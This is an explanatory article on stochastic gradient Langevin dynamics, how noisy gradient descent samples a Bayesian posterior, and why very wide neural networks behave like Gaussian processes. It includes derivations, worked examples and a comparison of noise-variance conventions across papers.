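# Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics and the Bayesian reading of wide neural networks

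## What does it mean to say that a trained network gives a Bayesian answer?

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is a method for fitting a statistical model, such as a neural network, to data. Each step moves the model's parameters slightly in a direction that reduces the error, as ordinary training does, and then adds a random push of a carefully chosen size. The push keeps the parameters from settling. If the steps are small and the run is long, the share of time that the parameters spend in any region approaches the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to that region. If the network also has very many units in each layer, its average prediction over the run approaches the answer of Gaussian process regression, a statistical technique that involves no network and no training.

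### Networks and how they train

A neural network is a function f(x; w). It takes an input x, say the pixel values of an image, and returns a number that depends on a long list of adjustable numbers w, the weights. With a single hidden layer the function is

f(x; w) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(vⱼ · x + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to N.

Each of the N hidden units computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant bⱼ and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, called the activation function. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. The list w contains all the weights aⱼ and vⱼ and the constants bⱼ. The number of units N is called the width. A deep network stacks several such layers, each taking the output of the layer below as its input. In a convolutional network, which is often used for images, the number of channels corresponds to the width.

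Training starts from n examples, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ, and looks for weights that make the outputs match the targets. The measure of mismatch throughout is half the sum of squared errors,

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)².

Gradient descent computes the direction in which L rises fastest and takes a step of size η the opposite way, over and over. Weight decay adds a pull towards zero, of strength γ, so that one step reads

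w ← w − η (∇L(w) + γw).

When the number of examples n is large, computing the full gradient takes a lot of computation, so practitioners estimate it from a mini-batch, a small random subset of the examples, and scale the result up to the size of the whole set. This method is called stochastic gradient descent. Like gradient descent on the full set, it ends with a single list of weights, which the user then uses to make predictions.

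### Bayes' rule for weights

A Bayesian treats the weights as unknown quantities and keeps track of how probable each setting is. The prior is the probability assigned before seeing data. The usual choice gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w². The likelihood is the probability of the observed targets if a given w were the true one. Here it rests on the assumption that each target equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, the probability of w after seeing the data:

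p(w | data) ∝ exp(−L(w)/σ²) · exp(−‖w‖²/2σ_w²).

The symbol ∝ leaves out a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The most probable w minimises L(w) + (σ²/2σ_w²)‖w‖², which is the loss with weight decay of strength γ = σ²/σ_w². So ordinary training with weight decay already searches for the peak of a posterior. People sometimes call such training Bayesian for this reason, but this section is about a much stronger claim.

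A Bayesian prediction does not use the peak. It averages the outputs of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

f̄(x₀) = ∫ f(x₀; w) p(w | data) dw.

This is the posterior mean at a new input x₀, and a network used in this way is a Bayesian neural network. Under the model, no other prediction has a lower expected squared error. The average is over outputs rather than weights. Swapping two hidden units changes w but leaves the function unchanged, so an average of weights would be meaningless.

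In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, from the early 1990s, Neal fitted a network with 16 hidden units to 200 noisy examples of where a two-jointed robot arm ends up for given joint angles. Conventional training without weight decay overfitted, so the error on fresh examples fell and then rose again. Neal then simulated a random process whose long-run distribution is the posterior, discarded the first half of the run, and averaged the outputs of 250 networks collected in the second half. The averaged output had a test error of 0.00559, slightly better than any conventional run. Noise in the data alone accounts for about 0.005 of that error. The simulation needed half a million gradient computations over the full data set, which took about four hours on a machine of the time. The improvement was small and the problem was a toy one, but the Bayesian run didn't need a validation set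 (examples held back to decide when to stop), as conventional training seemed to.

Neal (1994), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, identified two difficulties with doing this at scale. The integral over weights takes a great deal of computation, and a prior over weights has no obvious relation to what a person knows about the problem, because that knowledge concerns the function, not the weights. The way around the second difficulty is to ask what functions the prior implies. If the weights are drawn at random from the prior, the network computes a random function, which has a simple description when the network is wide.

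### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. It is fully determined by a mean function, usually taken as zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), the field's textbook, uses the kernel exp(−½|x − x′|²) as its running example. Under this kernel, outputs are nearly equal at nearby inputs and almost unrelated at distant ones.

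With a Gaussian process as the prior over functions, and Gaussian noise of variance σ² on the targets, Bayes' rule needs only linear algebra. Write K for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k₀ for the list of kernel values between the new input x₀ and each training input, I for the identity matrix and y for the list of targets. The book's chapter *Regression* derives the posterior mean and variance at x₀:

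f̄(x₀) = k₀ · (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

V(x₀) = k(x₀, x₀) − k₀ · (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k₀

The vector k₀ measures how strongly the new input resembles each training input. The inverse matrix corrects for similarity among the training inputs, so that ten near-copies of one example do not count as ten independent pieces of evidence. The term σ²I limits how far the prediction moves to match any single target. When σ² = 0, the mean passes through every target. In the variance, the first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it.

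For example, suppose there is one training point with target 1, the kernel equals 1 between any input and itself, and σ² = 0.25. At the training input, the prediction is 1/1.25 = 0.8, which is below the target because some of the target may be noise. At a new input whose kernel value with the training point is 0.6, the prediction is 0.6/1.25 = 0.48 and the variance is 1 − 0.36/1.25 ≈ 0.71. Far from the training point, where the kernel value is 0, the prediction is 0 and the variance returns to its prior value of 1.

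The mean is linear in the targets, so doubling every yᵢ doubles every prediction. The variance depends only on where the inputs lie, not on the targets. The computation needed to handle K grows as the cube of n, so for an example with 44,484 training points, Rasmussen and Williams used an approximation built on 4,096 of them.

### The claim

The statement that a trained network gives a Bayesian answer is a chain of three links.

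1. Gradient descent with weight decay and added Gaussian noise, run for long enough with small enough steps, produces weights that are samples from a Bayesian posterior.
2. A very wide network with random Gaussian weights computes a random function from a Gaussian process, whose kernel, the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, follows from the architecture and the prior variances of the weights.
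3. The output of the trained network, averaged over the run, therefore equals the posterior mean f̄(x₀) above, with the NNGP kernel in the place of k.

The noise adds a term √(2ηT) ξ to each training step, where ξ is a fresh vector of standard Gaussian random numbers and the temperature T sets the noise strength. In the long run, the probability of finding the weights at w is proportional to exp(−(L(w) + ½γ‖w‖²)/T), the Gibbs distribution. This matches the posterior when σ² = T and σ_w² = T/γ. These constants depend on the factor of ½ in the loss, which *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients* (Naveh, Ben David and colleagues, 2020) omits, giving σ² = T/2.

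The Bayesian answer in this sense is the network's average output. The output at one moment late in training is a single draw from the posterior, which scatters around that average with variance V(x₀). Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) note in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* that one can also obtain the average by training many networks, each with its own starting weights and noise, and averaging their outputs. Cohen, Malka and Ringel (2020), in *Learning curves for deep neural networks*, compare the network's output, seen as a surface over the space of inputs, to an elastic membrane. The training targets pin the membrane at certain points, the architecture determines how it stretches between them, and the injected noise makes it fluctuate. Gaussian process regression gives its average position.

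The weight decay, the temperature and the architecture determine the prior, and nobody need believe it. The user's choice of temperature also sets the assumed noise in the targets. Training at T = 0.01, for example, gives the answer of a statistician who thinks the targets have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, even if the targets are exact. The equality guarantees correct inference from these assumptions, but not that they suit the problem.

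### Where the claim came from

Neal's work in the early 1990s already contained both ingredients: sampling network weights with noisy dynamics, and the Gaussian process limit of networks with one hidden layer. Williams soon gave explicit kernel formulas for some such networks in *Computing with Infinite Networks*. Sampling became practical for large data sets when Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced the full gradient with a mini-batch estimate and shrank the step size towards zero, so that the injected noise eventually dominates the mini-batch noise. They tested the method on a mixture of Gaussians, logistic regression and independent component analysis, but not on neural networks.

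Interest in wide networks returned with deep learning. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended the infinite-width limit to networks of any depth by taking the layer widths to infinity one after another, while Matthews and colleagues (2018) let all the widths grow together.

Zohar Ringel's group in Jerusalem then joined the two sides. Ben-David and Ringel (2019), in *The role of a layer in deep neural networks*, derive the whole chain in one short section while pursuing a different goal, though their noise variance is off by a factor of two. Cohen and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2019, derive the chain again to predict how error falls with more data; their 2020 version credits the correspondence to Naveh and colleagues. Naveh and colleagues give the fullest treatment of the three. They tie the view of gradient descent as approximate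 Bayesian inference to a concrete distribution over functions, and they compare trained networks' outputs with analytical predictions. They write that, to their knowledge, earlier work on this view had done neither.

### Why it matters

If the chain holds, one can compute the averaged network's prediction on a new input without training anything, using a formula that depends on the architecture, the weight decay, the temperature and the data but not on the weights. One can also use the formula to study questions that would otherwise take thousands of training runs, such as how the error depends on n or on the choice of activation function.

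The Bayesian reading also bears on the old puzzle of why a network with far more weights than examples, which can fit them in countless ways, doesn't necessarily pick a bad fit. In the limit of infinite width the number of weights is infinite, yet the averaged prediction is that of Gaussian process regression, which has no special tendency to overfit. Ringel and colleagues make the more modest claim that over-parametrisation is at the very least not strictly detrimental.

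The formula's simplicity is also the best reason to doubt that it covers much of modern practice. Its predictions are linear in the targets, which makes it a linear model in the statistical sense. Ringel and colleagues note that researchers studied linear models extensively without getting anything that performs like a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. They add that networks used in practice rarely reach the infinite-width limit. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, explain that the NNGP emerges when the network is very wide and the training points are few, and that in this limit the network's internal representation of an input does not depend on the training targets. The formula therefore cannot fully describe a network that learns to detect edges or faces because doing so helps with the task.

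## Why does gradient descent with added noise sample from a Bayesian posterior?

The first step of the argument, from noisy training to a posterior over weights, doesn't depend on the network's width, or even on the model being a neural network. Under gradient descent with added noise, the weights move much as a small particle does in a liquid, drifting towards lower energy while molecules knock it about. Physicists worked out long ago how much of its time such a particle spends in each place in the long run, and their formula has the same form as Bayes' rule.

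### From training steps to the Langevin equation

Each step uses the full data set. The loss and the weight decay combine into a single function, the energy:

U(w) = L(w) + ½γ‖w‖²

Its gradient is ∇L(w) + γw, so gradient descent with weight decay is plain descent on U. One step of noisy training is

w ← w − η∇U(w) + √(2ηT) ξ,

where ξ holds a fresh standard Gaussian number for every weight.

The noise at each step scales with the square root of η so that its total variance over a stretch of training doesn't depend on the step size. A stretch of length t contains t/η steps, and each adds a random push with variance 2ηT. The pushes partly cancel, but their variances add, giving a total of 2Tt. The total pull of the gradient also stays the same, because smaller steps mean more of them. If the pushes shrank in proportion to η instead, the noise would vanish in the limit of small steps, and if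 they didn't shrink at all, it would swamp the gradient.

In that limit the steps merge into a continuous motion, the Langevin equation:

dw = −∇U(w) dt + √(2T) dB

Here dB is the increment of Brownian motion, Gaussian noise with variance dt in every coordinate. At T = 0 the equation describes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

### The distribution that does not change

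A single run follows a jagged, unpredictable path. Now imagine a great many runs on the same data with different noise, and let p(w, t) be the density of runs near w at time t. This density evolves smoothly and predictably, according to the Fokker-Planck equation:

∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇U) + T∇²p

The symbol ∇· stands for the divergence, which measures net flow out of a point, and ∇² for the sum of the second derivatives.

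For one weight, the derivation takes a few lines. In a short time h the weight changes by −U′(w)h + √(2Th) ξ. Take any smooth function g(w) that is zero outside some bounded region, and ask how its average over the runs changes. Expanding g to second order, and using the fact that ξ averages to 0 and ξ² to 1, gives an average change of h times

∫ (−U′g′ + Tg″) p dw.

Integrating by parts moves the derivatives from g onto p and turns this into ∫ g [(U′p)′ + Tp″] dw. The change in the average is also h times ∫ g (∂p/∂t) dw. The two agree for every choice of g only if ∂p/∂t = (U′p)′ + Tp″, which is the equation above in one dimension. Helias and colleagues derive it by a longer route and remark that it is exact when the noise is Gaussian and white. *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent* (2021) points out that an equation of this form holds for any drift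 combined with Brownian noise. Noisy gradient descent is the special case in which the drift is the downhill gradient of a single function.

To see why that matters, write the equation as a conservation law, ∂p/∂t = −∇·J, with the probability current

J = −p∇U − T∇p.

The first term carries runs downhill. The second carries them from crowded places to empty ones. Now try the Gibbs distribution,

p*(w) = exp(−U(w)/T) / Z,

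where the constant Z makes the total probability one. By the chain rule, ∇p* = −(p*/T)∇U, so the second term of the current is +p*∇U. It cancels the first exactly, at every point. With no current anywhere, the density does not change in time. Physicists call this situation detailed balance, because the traffic between any two neighbouring points is equal in both directions.

This textbook argument doesn't rule out runs that diverge to infinity in finite time, because the cancellation is a local check and would hold even if probability were lost this way. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* that this cannot happen if the loss is smooth and non-negative and there is weight decay. The proof doesn't cover networks with the ReLU activation (zero for negative inputs, the identity for positive ones), because their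 loss has kinks, though researchers routinely apply the result to them.

Because the noise acts in every direction, runs from any initial weights eventually approach the same Gibbs distribution, although this may take a very long time.

The Gibbs distribution favours wide valleys as well as deep ones. Suppose a one-dimensional energy landscape has two valleys, the second ten times as wide as the first but with its floor higher by 0.1. At T = 0.1, the height difference multiplies the second valley's relative probability by e⁻¹, about 0.37, and the width multiplies it by 10, so the runs spend about 3.7 times as long there as in the first. At T = 0.01, the height factor falls to e⁻¹⁰, and the runs hardly visit the second valley. Smith and Le (2017) give this a Bayesian reading in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, in which the chance of finding the weights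 in a valley is proportional to the posterior probability of the whole valley. They think this explains why a single draw from the posterior often has a lower test error than the weights at the minimum.

### Reading the exponent as a prior and a likelihood

The energy is a sum, so the Gibbs distribution is a product:

p*(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T) · exp(−γ‖w‖²/2T)

The posterior that Bayes' rule gave earlier is

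p(w | data) ∝ exp(−L(w)/σ²) · exp(−‖w‖²/2σ_w²).

The distribution sampled by noisy gradient descent is the same as the Bayesian posterior if their exponents match term by term. The loss terms match when σ² = T, and the weight terms match when σ_w² = T/γ. Up to additive constants, the loss part of the energy divided by T is then the negative log likelihood, and the weight-decay part divided by T is the negative log prior. The two equations therefore translate between training settings and Bayesian assumptions.

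Since T appears in both formulas, halving it at fixed γ halves both the assumed noise variance and the prior variance. The peak of the posterior stays at the minimum of U, and the distribution narrows around it. Changing the assumed noise but not the prior requires changing γ in the same proportion as T. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) expresses this distinction in terms of powers. Raising only the likelihood to the power 1/T gives the exact posterior of the same model with noise variance Tσ², whereas researchers studying "cold posteriors" also raise the prior to that power.

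Training can approach the noiseless limit with γ fixed. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) presents a theory of networks built on attention, the core operation of transformers. It takes this limit by shrinking the noise variance and the prior variance by the same factor. The weight decay stays constant while the injected noise fades, so the update approaches gradient flow with weight decay.

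If the true noise level is known, the temperature T can be chosen so that the long-run distribution of Langevin training equals the Bayes-optimal posterior. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) shows this for networks with a quadratic activation, assuming that the targets have Gaussian noise of variance Δ and that the regularisation term matches the prior. The required temperature is T = Δ/α, where the constant α comes from the way the dynamics scale the loss.

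With the squared loss, any temperature gives a valid posterior for some noise level, because the variance of the Gaussian likelihood is a free parameter. The cross-entropy loss, which is standard for classification, has no such parameter. Its sum over the examples is already the negative log likelihood, so the dynamics sample the posterior at T = 1, as Smith and Le's derivation shows.

### Why papers disagree about the noise variance

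Matching exponents also explains the σ² = T/2 of Naveh and colleagues. Their loss is the full sum of squares, so the data part of their Gibbs distribution is exp(−Σᵢ(fᵢ − yᵢ)²/T), where fᵢ is the network's output on example i. A Gaussian likelihood is proportional to exp(−Σᵢ(fᵢ − yᵢ)²/(2σ²)), so the two match when σ² = T/2.

Other papers average over the examples instead of summing. Tsipory and colleagues use half the mean of the squared errors, and Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, use the mean without the half. Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, also define the loss as a mean, but they multiply it by the number of terms in the update, which brings it back to half the sum. The prior variance is T/γ in every case, but the noise variance per target differs:

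| Loss in the update | Noise variance σ² | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| ½ Σ (f − y)² | T | Helias and colleagues, Bauer and colleagues |
| Σ (f − y)² | T/2 | Naveh and colleagues |
| (1/2n) Σ (f − y)² | nT | Tsipory and colleagues |
| (1/n) Σ (f − y)² | nT/2 | Göring and colleagues |

Göring and colleagues give the data noise as T/2, but their likelihood has an extra factor of 1/n, so the variance for a single target is nT/2.

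When the loss is averaged over examples, the assumed noise variance σ² depends on the size of the data set. With half the mean squared error and T = 0.001, σ² is 1 for 1,000 examples and 10 for 10,000. If T stays fixed as the data set grows, each example counts for less, and the posterior doesn't sharpen as it should with more evidence. To keep σ² fixed, T must fall as 1/n, and γ must fall in proportion to T to keep the prior the same.

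If you multiply the loss, the weight decay and the temperature by the same constant and divide the step size by it, every update stays the same. This makes it easy to convert between conventions. For example, Naveh and colleagues' training on the sum of squares with settings T, γ and η takes the same steps as training on half the sum of squares with T/2, γ/2 and 2η.

### One weight, worked in full

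Take the model f(x; w) = wx with a single training point, x = 2 and y = 3, and set γ = 1 and T = 0.5. The energy is

U(w) = ½(2w − 3)² + ½w²,

and its derivative is 2(2w − 3) + w = 5w − 6. Since 2T = 1, the training step is

w ← w − η(5w − 6) + √η ξ.

*From the dynamics.* The noise averages to zero, so the mean m over many runs follows m ← m − η(5m − 6). It stops moving when 5m = 6, at m = 1.2. For the variance V, each step multiplies a run's distance from the mean by (1 − 5η), and so multiplies the variance by (1 − 5η)², and then the noise adds η:

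V ← (1 − 5η)² V + η

The two effects balance when (10 − 25η)V = 1. The 25η term is the error from taking finite steps, and it vanishes as η goes to zero, leaving V = 0.1. If the starting weight is fixed, the weight's distribution is Gaussian after every step, because each step rescales a Gaussian and adds Gaussian noise. The equilibrium distribution in this limit is therefore Gaussian with mean 1.2 and variance 0.1.

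*From Bayes' rule.* The dictionary gives σ² = 0.5 and σ_w² = 0.5/1 = 0.5. The likelihood is proportional to exp(−(3 − 2w)²) and the prior to exp(−w²), so the posterior is proportional to

exp(−(5w² − 12w + 9)) ∝ exp(−5(w − 1.2)²).

This is a Gaussian with mean 1.2 and variance 1/10, the same as before.

A weight of 1.5 would fit the target exactly, but the prior pulls the average weight down to 1.2, so the model's average prediction at x = 2 is 2.4. Gaussian process regression gives the same result. Under the prior, the outputs at x and x′ have covariance 0.5·x·x′, which is 2 at the training input, so the prediction is 2/(2 + 0.5) × 3 = 2.4. The model is a Gaussian process even with only one weight, because its output is linear in that weight.

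Helias and colleagues set the calculation for many weights as an exercise. If the rows of X are the training inputs, the equilibrium covariance of the weights is T(XᵀX + γI)⁻¹, and the posterior covariance from Bayes' rule is the same matrix.

### Weight decay is what makes the prior

Suppose the example has a second weight, so that f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the training input is (2, 0). The second weight has no effect on the training error, so only weight decay and noise act on it. Its distribution settles to mean 0 and variance T/γ = 0.5, the same as its prior. In general, directions in weight space that the data don't constrain keep their prior spread, and a network with far more weights than examples has many such directions.

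Without weight decay, the first weight still settles around 1.5, but nothing constrains the second, so its variance, 2Tt, grows without limit. After a time t = 100 its typical size is 10, and predictions for any input with x₂ ≠ 0 are off by a corresponding amount. This happens because the prior variance T/γ goes to infinity as γ goes to zero. The prior becomes flat over the whole infinite range of weights, which is not a probability distribution, and the constant Z is infinite. Tsipory and colleagues guarantee a finite Z by combining weight decay with a loss that never goes below zero.

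A proper prior may still be unreasonable. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of N terms aⱼφ(·), so under the prior its variance is N times the variance of one term. If the prior variance of each output weight doesn't depend on N, the outputs of a random network grow with width. At T = 0.01 and γ = 1, the prior variance of each weight is 0.01, and going from 100 hidden units to 10,000 makes the typical output under the prior ten times larger.

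The remedy is to make the prior variance shrink as 1/N. Since that variance is T/γ, either the temperature T must fall as 1/N or the weight decay γ must grow in proportion to N. Naveh and colleagues scale the weight decay, because scaling the temperature would also change the assumed noise in the targets. In the example, a prior variance of 1/N requires γ = 0.01N, which is 1 for a width of 100 and 100 for a width of 10,000. In a deep network, each unit sums over the units in the layer below, so each layer's weight decay must grow with the width of the layer below. The first layer's weight decay must grow with the number of input features.

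The proof still holds if each layer has its own decay. The term ½γ‖w‖² becomes ½Σᵢγᵢwᵢ², the drift is still the gradient of a single function, and weight i has prior variance T/γᵢ. Göring and colleagues use one decay for the input weights and another for the output weights. They describe the prior as set by the initial weights, which is true only because they choose the decay to match. Different initial weights with the same decay would lead to the same equilibrium.

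Bauer and colleagues use another scaling, in which the temperature falls as 1/N and the prior variance of the output weights as 1/N². This allows the hidden layers to keep adapting to the targets even in very wide networks. The correspondence between noisy gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior holds for any of these scalings, but they lead to different limits as the width grows.

### The noise must match the gradient

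The cancellation in the current requires the noise to have the same strength in every weight and no correlation between weights. For example, suppose the two-weight model has a second training input, (0, 2), also with target 3. Each weight now fits its own target, and the two problems are identical. If the noise on the second weight has twice the variance of the noise on the first, the second weight's mean is still 1.2, but its variance is 0.2 instead of 0.1. This matches the Bayesian posterior only if we assume that the noise in the second target has twice the variance of the noise in the first, and give the second weight a wider prior. When a training input involves both weights, as is usual in a network, even changing these assumptions generally fails to produce a match, because unequal noise changes the weights' relative spread without moving their mean, whereas under Bayes' rule the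 mean generally moves too.

Noise can be stronger in some directions than others and still leave the Gibbs distribution stationary, provided the gradient is scaled to match. Let a fixed positive-definite matrix A, called a preconditioner, multiply the gradient, and give the noise covariance 2TA per unit time. The probability current is then −A(p∇U + T∇p), which is zero for the Gibbs distribution because the bracket is zero. *Laplacian Smoothing Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2019) uses this proof to justify a sampler that smooths its gradients. *A Complete Recipe for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2015) proves a more general version, in which the matrix may vary with the weights if the drift includes a correction term for that variation.

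Göring and colleagues use a common notation in which the network's output is divided by a power of N, instead of shrinking the prior variance of the output weights. Dividing by √N is equivalent to leaving the output undivided and preconditioning the output weights, with their gradient and noise variance both multiplied by 1/N. It therefore samples the same posterior over functions as a prior variance proportional to 1/N does.

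The condition excludes some methods that seem natural. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient according to that gradient's recent size, and adding equal noise to every weight would then not, in general, sample from the posterior. Mini-batch noise also fails the condition because, as Smith and Le note, its covariance depends on the current weights and is not proportional to the identity matrix.

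### Any width, any architecture

The proof assumes nothing about the network's architecture or width, because the function f enters only through the loss. It requires only a finite Z, runs that don't escape to infinity, and matched noise. Bauer and colleagues apply it in the same form to deep networks and to recurrent ones, which reuse one set of weights at every time step, and *Phase Transitions in Attention* applies it to attention.

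A narrow network has no formula for its average prediction under the posterior. For a network with one hidden layer, Göring and colleagues expand the squared error in the posterior and find terms that couple every hidden unit to every other one. The posterior therefore does not split into independent pieces, and they call it analytically intractable. Noisy training still samples from it, but the average prediction has to come from running the dynamics. As the width N goes to infinity, with the output divided by √N, they show that the coupling terms no longer affect the distribution of the hidden units' input weights, which returns to the prior.

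## Why does a very wide network behave like a Gaussian process, before and after seeing data?

A very wide network, unlike a narrow one, has a formula for its average prediction because its outputs behave approximately like a Gaussian process. Each output is a sum over many hidden units, and when the weights are drawn at random from the prior, each unit contributes a small random amount. By the central limit theorem, the sum is approximately Gaussian. The data affect the network only through the likelihood, which depends on the weights only through the outputs, so the result for the prior extends to the posterior with little further argument.

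### One hidden layer

A network with d input features and N hidden units computes f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(hⱼ(x)), where hⱼ(x) = vⱼ · x + bⱼ is the input to hidden unit j. Under the prior, each input weight has variance C_w/d, each bias has variance C_b, and each output weight has variance C_w/N, where C_w and C_b are constants that do not depend on N.

The quantity hⱼ(x) is a sum of Gaussian variables with fixed coefficients, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width. Its values at two inputs have covariance

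K⁰(x, x′) = C_b + C_w (x · x′)/d.

Each hidden unit has its own independently drawn weights, so the output is a sum of N independent terms aⱼφ(hⱼ(x)) with the same distribution. Each term has mean zero, because aⱼ has mean zero and is independent of hⱼ, and variance proportional to 1/N. If that variance is finite, the central limit theorem makes the sum Gaussian as N → ∞. The same argument works for any weighted combination of the outputs at several inputs, because this is also a sum of N independent terms. When every such combination is Gaussian, the outputs are jointly Gaussian, which is the definition of a Gaussian process.

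To find the kernel, multiply out f(x)f(x′). This gives N² terms of the form aⱼaₖφ(hⱼ(x))φ(hₖ(x′)). Those with j ≠ k average to zero, and the N terms with j = k each contribute C_w/N times the same average, so

K¹(x, x′) = C_w E[φ(u)φ(u′)],

where u and u′ are Gaussian with mean zero and covariances given by K⁰. This is the NNGP kernel for one hidden layer. A bias on the output would add C_b. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, derive it in this way and point out that all the randomness comes from the weights, since the inputs are fixed.

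Nothing in the calculation of K¹ used a large N, so a network with ten hidden units has exactly the same covariance as one with ten million. Only the shape of the distribution changes. To see how, hold the hidden weights fixed and let only the output weights vary. The outputs are then exactly Gaussian, with covariance

A(x, x′) = (C_w/N) Σⱼ φ(hⱼ(x))φ(hⱼ(x′)).

A new draw of the hidden weights gives a different A, so a finite network's prior is a mixture of Gaussians with different covariances. As the width grows, A becomes an average over more units and converges to K¹. With ReLU units and no biases, the variance A(x, x) has a relative standard deviation of √(5/N), which is 22% at width 100 and 2.2% at width 10,000. The kurtosis of the output (its fourth moment divided by its squared variance, which is 3 for a Gaussian) is 3 + 15/N, so it falls from 18 with one unit to 3.15 with a hundred.

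The limit requires the variance of the output weights to scale as 1/N, which keeps the output of order one as the width N grows. If the variance scaled as 1/N², the output would shrink to zero. To match this prior variance in training, the output weights need a weight decay of γ = TN/C_w.

### Deeper networks

Adding layers repeats the argument. Suppose the first hidden layer is already infinitely wide. The inputs to the units of the second layer are then independent draws from a Gaussian process with kernel K¹ (now including the bias term C_b), just as the inputs to the first layer's units were Gaussian with covariance K⁰. The calculation above goes through with K¹ in place of K⁰, and so on up the network:

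Kˡ(x, x′) = C_b + C_w E[φ(u)φ(u′)], where u and u′ have covariances given by Kˡ⁻¹.

The average is over two Gaussian variables, so the kernel for a pair of inputs depends on only three numbers from the layer below: Kˡ⁻¹(x, x), Kˡ⁻¹(x, x′) and Kˡ⁻¹(x′, x′).

This derivation takes the widths to infinity one layer at a time, starting from the input, but in a real network all the layers are finite at once. With a finite first layer, the units of the second layer all depend on the same random first-layer units, so they aren't independent and the ordinary central limit theorem doesn't apply. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proves the result with all the widths growing together. The proof uses a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables, whose joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Hidden units are exchangeable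 because their labels are arbitrary.

Lee and colleagues derive this another way in an appendix. At any width, the inputs to one layer are exactly Gaussian given the matrix A of the layer below, so the network amounts to a chain of random matrices, each drawn given the previous one. The variance of each step shrinks as 1/N, so in the infinite-width limit every matrix becomes deterministic and the chain turns into the recursion above.

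### The ReLU kernel, and what depth does to it

For ReLU units the average has a closed form. Write q = Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) and q′ = Kˡ⁻¹(x′, x′), and define the angle θ by cos θ = Kˡ⁻¹(x, x′)/√(qq′). Then

Kˡ(x, x′) = C_b + (C_w/2π) √(qq′) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ].

As an example, take C_w = 2 and C_b = 0, and two inputs at right angles, each with squared length d. Then K⁰ is 2 for each input with itself and 0 for the pair. Because C_w = 2, the value for an input with itself stays at 2 in every layer. For the pair, θ = π/2, so one hidden layer gives K¹ = 2/π ≈ 0.64. A second hidden layer raises this to 0.99 and a third to 1.21.

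If we now condition the Gaussian process on one training point, the first input with target 1, and assume observation noise variance σ² = 0.5, its prediction at the second input is the kernel value between the two inputs divided by 2.5. A linear model predicts 0, one hidden layer predicts 0.25, and three hidden layers predict 0.48. More depth increases the prior correlation between the outputs at the two inputs, and as the depth goes to infinity the prediction tends to 0.8 at every input of this length.

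With tanh units, Lee and colleagues find that all inputs come to look alike as depth grows if the bias variance dominates, while even similar inputs drift apart if the weight variance dominates. In both regimes the kernel loses information about the inputs exponentially fast with depth. The loss is much slower on the boundary between the regimes, and the Gaussian process predicted best when its weight and bias variances were near that boundary.

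Most activation functions, including tanh, have no closed-form kernel, but the average that defines the kernel is only a two-dimensional integral. Lee and colleagues rescale all inputs to the same length, compute the integral once on a grid of variances and correlations, and then interpolate. Building the kernel this way usually takes less time than solving the linear system for the prediction.

### Which architectures have such a limit

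In a convolutional network, the number of channels goes to infinity while the filter size and the image size stay fixed. The kernel compares a position in one image with a position in another, and each layer averages these comparisons over the filter's window. Bahri and colleagues show that if the output layer reads every position separately, the final kernel compares only matching positions in the two images. If the network first pools its features over positions, the final kernel compares every position in one image with every position in the other. In residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, the kernel gains an extra term proportional to the previous layer's kernel.

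Recurrent networks, networks with attention layers and several kinds of graph network also have Gaussian process limits. The most general treatment uses Yang's tensor programs, which describe a network as a list of operations that either multiply a vector by a random weight matrix or apply a function to each entry of one or more vectors. A program may use the same matrix more than once, as a recurrent network does at each time step. In the limit, products with the same matrix are correlated, while products with different matrices are independent. Attention requires a small extension to the formalism.

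### After the data

*Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) contains the central result for the posterior. Earlier work, including that of Matthews and colleagues, found close agreement between finite Bayesian networks and Gaussian processes in some experiments but did not prove convergence.

By the theorem, if the prior over functions converges weakly to some limit as the width grows, then the posterior over functions converges weakly to the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the limiting prior. Weak convergence means that the average of every bounded continuous function of the outputs converges. The theorem requires the likelihood to be bounded and continuous, to be the same at every width, and to depend on the weights only through the outputs on the training inputs. The data must also have a positive average likelihood under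 the limiting prior.

The proof is short. Write ℓ(f) for the likelihood of the targets given the outputs. For any bounded continuous function h, Bayes' rule says

posterior average of h = (prior average of h·ℓ) / (prior average of ℓ).

Both h·ℓ and ℓ are bounded and continuous, so weak convergence of the prior makes the numerator and the denominator converge. The denominator's limit is positive, so the ratio converges too.

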